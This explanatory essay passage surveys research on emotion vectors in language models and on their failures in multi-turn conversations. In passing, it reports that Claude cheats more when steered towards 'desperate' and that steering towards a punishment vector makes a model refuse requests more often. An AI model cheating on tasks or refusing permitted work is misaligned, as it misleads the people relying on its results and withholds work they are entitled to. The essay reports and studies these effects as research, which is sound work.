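GPT-2 avoids this problem because it dates from 2019, before today's assistants existed. Jeong extracted emotion vectors from a base version with 124 million weights and used them to steer it. In one test, he steered the continuation of an aggressive text towards "calm". The probability of anger estimated by a separate emotion classifier fell from 94.5% to 4.1% when he doubled the steering strength from 0.01 to 0.02. Across nine small models, both base and instruction-tuned, the classifier detected a shift in the expected direction in 37 of 40 comparisons.

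So even a small base model, trained before chatbots were common, has directions that control the emotional tone of its writing. Jeong didn't test whether they also affect its decisions. Steering badly degraded the text of some models. For the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, raising the steering strength tenfold increased the text's perplexity from about 15 to 1,870, which means it was close to gibberish.

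The geometry of the vectors has partly held up in other models. Hollowell found much of it in a base version of Gemma 2, and *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found much of it in two instruction-tuned models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. In those two, the main direction matched human ratings of pleasantness about as well as in Claude, with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. The match with intensity depended on which model had written the stories, peaking at 0.45 with stories by Gemma but only 0.21 with stories by Apertus. Neither study steered its models.

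Hollowell got a mostly negative result on a harder test, which used 12 messages that Sofroniew and colleagues had written to imply an emotion without naming it. In one, the writer has been unemployed for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. In Claude, the matching vector generally responded strongly. In the base version of Gemma 2, the intended emotion's vector never had the highest reading. After Hollowell corrected for some vectors giving high readings on everything, the intended emotion ranked in the top 15 of 171 for all 12 messages. He doesn't count this as a success, because he chose the correction after seeing the first result. He also took the readings at the end of the user's message, where they predict the reply less well in Claude too. So it is still unclear how well these vectors pick up implied emotions in a base model.

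Post-training can also strengthen existing emotional behaviour. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* reports that Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that Gemma 3 acts increasingly frustrated and distressed when users keep rejecting its answers. Hollowell adds that the base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo were about equally prone to distress in that study, and that instruction tuning increased the tendency in Gemma. Claude, by contrast, became more restrained after post-training. These results suggest that the basic range of emotional behaviour comes from pretraining, while developers' choices in post-training affect how readily a model shows it.

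### When steering starts to work

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) used checkpoints saved during the pretraining of CrystalCoder, an open model. For each checkpoint, it made a steering vector for each emotion from pairs of prompts with and without that emotion, and applied the vector in the top ten layers. ChatGPT then rated how emotional the model's output was.

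Steering towards anger had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through pretraining, after which the effect rose sharply. Steering towards fear also worked fairly early. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later, and the results for them were still inconclusive at the end. Well before steering towards anger worked, the model could write angrily when asked, so it had learned something about anger before it had a single usable direction for it.

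She and colleagues first trained each checkpoint briefly on dialogues so that it could follow instructions, so the checkpoints weren't pure base models. Every checkpoint got the same training, so it can't easily explain why steering worked only on the later ones. The strength of the steering may matter more. The researchers used the same multiplier throughout, so if the model's ordinary activations grew or shrank during pretraining, the steering would have been relatively weaker at some checkpoints than at others.

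### Rewards and a sense of how things are going

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) conclude in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* that reinforcement learning mostly uses a representation the model already has. One might expect it to create new emotion-like states instead, because it rewards and punishes the model's actions.

Researchers trained models to find their way through a text maze in which one emoji brought a reward and another a punishment. Neither emoji had obvious good or bad associations. They extracted one vector for rewarded routes and another for punished ones from the trained models' activations, and the two pointed in nearly opposite directions. Steering a model towards the punishment vector made it more negative, less confident in its answers and more likely to refuse requests. On maths problems, it got stuck in loops of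 self-doubt.

The same vectors had the same effects on models that had never been trained on the maze, so that training can't have created the representation from nothing. Hollowell reports that the representation is partly present even in models that have only been pretrained. Han and colleagues describe it as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals, and call this "functional welfare".

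How closely the welfare direction is related to emotion depends on the measure. Hollowell cites an R² of 0.948 between it and the pleasantness of emotion vectors. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosophical critique of this line of research, cites a cosine similarity of only 0.12 between the welfare and pleasantness directions. Both figures can be correct, because the emotion vectors may line up in nearly the same order along either direction even if most of the welfare direction concerns something other than emotion.

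### What "functional emotions" means

Sofroniew and colleagues define functional emotions as patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person under the influence of an emotion, and that result from the model's representations of emotion concepts. If Claude cheats more when the "desperate" vector is active, as a desperate person might, it has functional desperation in this sense.

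The definition covers only what the representations do, not whether being in such a state feels like anything, and none of the experiments tests for that. The researchers also list differences from human emotions. Claude has no heartbeat or hormones, and its emotion readings don't persist as a mood does. It also uses the same vectors for every character, whereas people experience their own emotions from a single point of view.

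Williams thinks even the functional claim goes too far if it implies that the model has states that play the role of pleasant or unpleasant feelings. Such feelings motivate people to seek more of something or to get away from it. They also affect attention, memory and judgement, so an anxious person notices threats and interprets ambiguous events pessimistically. Williams points out that nobody has tested whether emotion vectors have these wider effects. Sofroniew and colleagues also steered only along the vectors for particular emotions, not along the direction from unpleasant to pleasant.

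The preference experiment arguably comes closer to showing motivation than Williams suggests, since pleasant emotions made activities more attractive and unpleasant ones made them less so. But Claude only said which of two activities it would prefer, and didn't do either. In a study by Ren and colleagues that Williams also discusses, models could end a conversation at any point. They tended to end the kinds of conversation that they rated as making them less happy, though the link was much stronger in some models than in others. The link could also arise because a model has learned that certain topics are inappropriate, and so both ends those conversations and rates them as making it less happy.

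### Is it only a character?

A sceptic can accept every steering result and still say that Claude is simulating a character. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what desperate people do, and post-training trains it to write the part of an assistant. Steering with "desperate" then makes it write a desperate assistant, just as it could write a desperate bank robber.

Sofroniew and colleagues agree with most of this description. They think the emotion vectors are part of general machinery for modelling characters, which Claude inherited from pretraining. But they reject the word "only", because Claude does all its work by playing the Assistant character, so whatever shapes that character also shapes the code Claude writes and the emails it sends. In Anthropic's summary of the study, they compare the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

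This is good evidence that simulated desperation can cause harm, but it doesn't establish that the desperation is Claude's own. Williams argues that the emotion vectors could be closer to beliefs about how somebody feels, including the Assistant. An actor can keep track of a character's pain and act on it convincingly without being in pain. Claude uses the same vectors for everyone, which fits this interpretation. So does the finding that the vectors active when Claude expresses sadness in its normal voice are also active when a user asks it to play a sad character. Williams accepts that neither point is decisive, since people probably also use some of the same brain mechanisms for their own emotions and other people's. Claude may also mark emotions as its own somewhere the researchers haven't looked.

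The character explanation hardly weakens the case that next-token prediction yields useful representations of emotion. A predictor of human writing should learn how emotions affect what people do, and the steering experiments suggest that Claude applies this knowledge to the role it plays. If the emotional reactions belong to the Assistant character, giving the model a different role in the prompt should change which situations activate "desperate", and perhaps when the model cheats, whereas reactions that belong to the model itself should stay much the same in any role. Williams reports that Gilg and colleagues found a direction for preferences that does depend on the role, but Sofroniew and colleagues did not directly test this for the emotion vectors.

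## Why do models go wrong in conversations of many turns?

The texts in most of the experiments so far are short and contain everything the model needs. People who chat with an assistant often begin with a vague request and add details as they go. Models do much worse when they get the details of a task this way than when they get the same details all at once.

### One task in several messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took tasks that fit in one message and split each into pieces of information. In one task, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds one fact per message: Jay is fighting his sister, he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and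 2 melt every 15 minutes. After the fourth message, the answer appears to be three hours. The fifth message changes it to five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

The researchers did this for six tasks, with 90 to 120 instructions each, and ran 15 models ten times on every instruction. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. The tested model was not told that more information was coming. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues explain in the version published in 2026 that they scored each conversation by its best answer, so a model had several chances in a split conversation and only one otherwise.

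Here are the scores for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

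The middle column controls for rewording. Across all models, scores there averaged 95.1% of those for the original instruction, so rewording explains little of the loss.

Averaged over tasks and models, scores fell by 39% of their original value, not by 39 percentage points. The 2025 version also gives 35% in a figure caption, without explaining it, but the published version gives 39% there.

Many turns alone aren't enough to lower performance. When each message added two German sentences to translate, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as when they got the whole document at once. A new sentence doesn't change the translation of the earlier ones, whereas learning that Jay's snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

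### Able but unreliable

Laban and colleagues divide the loss into a drop in aptitude and a rise in unreliability. Aptitude is roughly how well a model does in its best runs on an instruction (the 90th percentile), and unreliability is the gap between that and its worst runs (the 10th percentile). For example, two models could both average 60% over ten instructions. If one always solves six and never solves the other four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If the other solves each of nine in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the last, its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

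Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by about 15% and raised unreliability by 112%. For GPT-4.1, aptitude fell from 82 to 71 while unreliability rose from 14 to 47. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still had an unreliability of about 30 even with the deliberate randomness in how they choose tokens turned off.

These measures exaggerate the contrast between changes in aptitude and unreliability on tasks where answers are only right or wrong. If a model solves an instruction in all ten runs when it is given whole but in only three when it is split, its aptitude on that instruction is still 100, and the entire loss counts as unreliability. But the result still shows that models can often solve the split version, which would be hard to explain if they had lost the ability.

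### Guesses that stay in the conversation

One of the simulated conversations shows how an early guess can lead to a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B had to work out a calorie total from six messages, and the right answer was 85,000. In its first reply, it made up four pastries that had nothing to do with the problem. It interpreted the user's later messages correctly, but by the fourth turn it was also updating figures for the invented pastries. Its final answer gave the calories for the mini blueberry muffins alone, which was only half of the calculation.

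Laban and colleagues found signs of the same thing in their other conversations. On Python and maths tasks, models scored an average of 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of a conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Even correct final programs were 27% longer than those written from a single instruction, perhaps because they included code left over from earlier attempts.

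The comparison of early and late answers shows only a correlation. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) found much less harm from premature answers in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. In their tests of four newer open models, the share of conversations that ended with a correct answer differed by no more than four percentage points between those with a premature answer and those without one. The models usually revised their answers when the remaining details arrived.

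In a better test, Laban and colleagues had the user end a split conversation by saying that the earlier answers were wrong and listing all the pieces again. GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it got such a list in a fresh conversation. The latest message contained the full list, so the model didn't need to find details further back. Something in the earlier conversation must be interfering, most likely the model's own answers. They are part of the text a predictor has to continue, and a text that has carefully described four pastries will probably mention them again.

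### Is ambiguity to blame?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, give a different explanation. They argue that the model can do the task but can't tell what the user wants. If C is the conversation so far, I is the user's intent and R is the reply, then

p(R | C) = Σ p(R | I) · p(I | C),

where the sum runs over the possible intents. The first factor is the ability to carry out a known intent, and the second is the ability to infer the intent from the conversation. Liu and colleagues say the second factor is the bottleneck. Users leave things out, so the same words can fit several intents, and a model will assume whatever an average user would want. A bigger or better-trained model can't recover details that the conversation doesn't contain. They also regard early guesses as sensible behaviour for a model whose training rewards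 helpfulness and penalises evasive replies.

Their remedy is a second language model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request and passes it to the assistant. The mediator follows general rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with successful single instructions. The table gives average scores on four of Laban's tasks.

| Model | Full instruction | Split | Split, with mediator |
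|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovers about 60% of the loss, a large effect. (Liu and colleagues print 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with full instructions, but its four scores average 91.1.) However, the mediator's success counts against their theory. It reads the same conversation as the assistant, and rewriting can't restore a detail that nobody mentioned. Its rules might contain information about a user's habits, but the published examples are general advice, such as collecting the figures the user gave and ignoring the assistant's speculation. So the conversation must have contained most of what the assistant needed.

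This is hardly surprising, because in Laban's method the user has always revealed every piece by the last message. The argument from ambiguity therefore doesn't explain why a model gets the final answer wrong. It does apply halfway through a conversation, when nobody could know yet that the snowballs melt, and to real users who never say what they want.

The formula also assumes that once a model knows the intent, the rest of the conversation doesn't affect how well the model carries it out. The test in which the user repeated everything suggests that it does. The main evidence that larger models can't help is a "relative performance degradation" of about 60% in models of every size. This looks like a misreading of Laban's results, in which 60% is roughly the share of their score that models *kept*, with a range of 51% to 66%. Models of different sizes could also have similar losses for many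 reasons.

Liu and colleagues have better evidence for their claim that the model usually has the facts but fails to work out how to apply them. Giving GPT-4o-mini a system that retrieves facts from earlier in the conversation raised its score only from 53.6 to 56.5, so forgetting probably isn't the main problem.

### Does the drop persist in newer models?

Models still lose accuracy in conversations of many turns, though the loss has shrunk in some areas. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test in early 2026 and found that the average drop had fallen from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python.

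Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested eight models in September 2026 on 414 of the same tasks. Average accuracy was 91.7% with one message and 55.4% with several. They scored only the final reply, which is stricter than counting the best one, so these figures can't tell us whether models have improved since 2025. Two of the newest models had these scores:

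| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna: one message | Several | Claude Sonnet 5: one message | Several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96% | 93% | 97% | 88% |
| School maths | 95% | 77% | 95% | 65% |
| Calls to software tools | 87% | 41% | 95% | 51% |
| Database queries | 94% | 43% | 94% | 42% |

The database results may reflect the test more than the models. Five of the eight models got either 45 or 46 of the 107 queries right, and such different models would be unlikely to score so similarly by chance.

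Chen and colleagues also had the user propose a change and then reject it. In one example, the user needs four bags, suggests two, then goes back to four. The right price is still $300, but a model may answer $150. Average accuracy fell to 47.4% in these conversations. When a model failed after a rejected proposal but had succeeded without one, the rejected content appeared in its answer about 60% of the time.

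Real users also change their minds. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested several kinds of change together in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*. After six changes to the request, GPT 5.5's accuracy on school maths fell from 99% to 80.5%. On 50 real programming problems it fell only from 86% to 80%, a difference of three problems. GPT 5.1's accuracy on the same programming problems fell from 72% to zero, but the model tended to use up its allowance of tool calls, so this isn't a clean measure of how well it followed the user.

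None of this is inevitable. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of models that look up information in documents, reports that at least one model kept nearly all its performance when a question was spread over several turns. Training can help too. Chen and colleagues trained four open models to answer a full conversation as the same model would answer a single complete request. Average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 51.1%, and Gemma 4 26B's accuracy on calls to software tools doubled from about 40% to 83% in conversations without proposed changes. This contradicts the claim that better training can't close the gap. (The studies that name their models don't include the strongest ones available in late 2026, which may do better.)

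### Checking that you have understood

People prevent many of these failures by checking that they understand each other as they talk. If Maria says the keys are in her coat, Tom might ask "The blue one?", and she might reply "No, the long one". Linguists call this conversational grounding, and it includes asking for clarification, acknowledging what someone said and repairing misunderstandings. It is different from grounding in the sense of how words connect to the world.

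*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared models' replies with people's in conversations from several dialogue datasets. The models made fewer attempts to establish shared understanding, known as grounding, and tended to write as if it already existed. Training on people's preferences between replies reduced these attempts further. Laban and colleagues cite a 2025 study of real chat logs, also led by Shaikh, in which people were 15 times as likely as models to ask follow-up questions.

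Post-training is partly responsible for models guessing instead of asking clarifying questions. Written dialogues contain plenty of these questions, so a good predictor of dialogue should learn roughly when people ask them. But a person comparing two replies to a vague request may well prefer the one that offers an answer, and training on many such choices would teach a model to guess.

Prediction training has its own limitation, though, because the text continues in the same way whatever the model predicts. Managing a conversation means choosing a reply partly for its effect on the other person and on later turns. A clarifying question, for example, is useful because of the answer it brings, but during pretraining the model never benefits from having asked a good one. It can learn that a question would be a plausible reply at a given point without learning what the question would achieve.

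Telling models about the problem helps little. When Laban and colleagues added a hint that the user would probably reveal the request gradually, scores rose by only about 1%. Kamiński and colleagues instead trained a probe to detect whether the user had yet to provide necessary information. Whenever the probe detected a gap, they instructed the model to ask one question instead of answering, and a simulated user supplied the missing detail. They compared this with asking only when information really was missing, and with asking at random but equally often. The table gives the percentage of conversations that succeeded.

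| What the model does | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies as usual | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Asks at random | 51.0 | 53.7 | 30.0 | 58.4 |
| Asks when the probe detects a gap | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
| Asks when there really is a gap | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
| Replies as usual, then sees all the user's messages restated | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |

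The timing of questions clearly matters, since random questions did a lot of harm. But for Qwen, even perfectly timed questions were worse than letting the model reply as usual. For Qwen and Granite, restating the user's messages helped far more than asking good questions. These models seem to have more trouble combining the details they receive than noticing that one is missing.

### Missing or unused?

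Suppose a model still answers "three hours" after the user mentions the melting snowballs. It may never have formed a usable representation of the new fact, or it may have formed one and repeated its earlier answer anyway. Both failures produce the same wrong answer, but only the first would count against the claim that prediction training builds good enough structure to follow a dialogue.

Most of the behavioural evidence suggests that models have the information they need but fail to use it. The same model often succeeds on another run and usually succeeds when it gets the pieces in one list. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* also found that some systems retrieved the evidence they needed and failed to use it in later turns. But information can be in the text without being in the activations where the model needs it. In summaries written after eight batches of documents, Laban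 and colleagues found that 20% of citations went to the latest batch and only 8% each to the second and third. Some details from those two batches may be missing from the activations by the time the model writes, much as models lose track of who has which drink in the middle of a long list.

Chen's rejected proposals make the distinction harder to draw. A model that answers $150 has evidently represented the number two. It may not represent that the user rejected that number, or it may represent the rejection in a way that has too little influence on the calculation.

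Probes are a natural way to find out, but the existing results are weak. Kamiński and colleagues used a probe on the activations to detect whether a conversation still lacked necessary information. It scored about 0.93, where chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1, but a classifier given only the words the user had written scored 0.91. The probe may therefore be detecting the words rather than any judgement the model has made. A failed probe can also mislead. Probes trained to recognise missing information in single questions mostly did no better than chance on conversations in the middle and late layers, although probes trained on conversations worked well.

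A good test would compare conversations that are identical until the user accepts or rejects the change from four bags to two. Researchers would train a probe to detect the decision from the model's activations, test it on new wordings, and then apply it to conversations where the model gets the price wrong. If the probe still detects "rejected" when the model answers $150, the model probably represented the decision but failed to use it. If the probe works only when the model answers correctly, the representation is probably missing from the activations they examined.

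Researchers could then test the cause with activation patching, copying activations from a successful run into a failed one, first at the user's decision and then at the last token before the answer. If the first patch corrects the price, the failed run probably hadn't represented the decision properly when the user made it. If only the second patch works, and the probe could decode the decision throughout, the model failed to retrieve or apply it. Kamiński and colleagues planned to steer their models to test whether the information they found affects behaviour, but they didn't run that experiment.

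Kwon's birdhouse study comes closest to such a test. Qwen2.5 3B represented people's wish for recognition, but its replies often didn't address that wish until Kwon steered the model. This is fairly good evidence that the model had a representation it didn't use enough, but the user's wish was in a single message, so the study doesn't show what happens to a representation over many turns.
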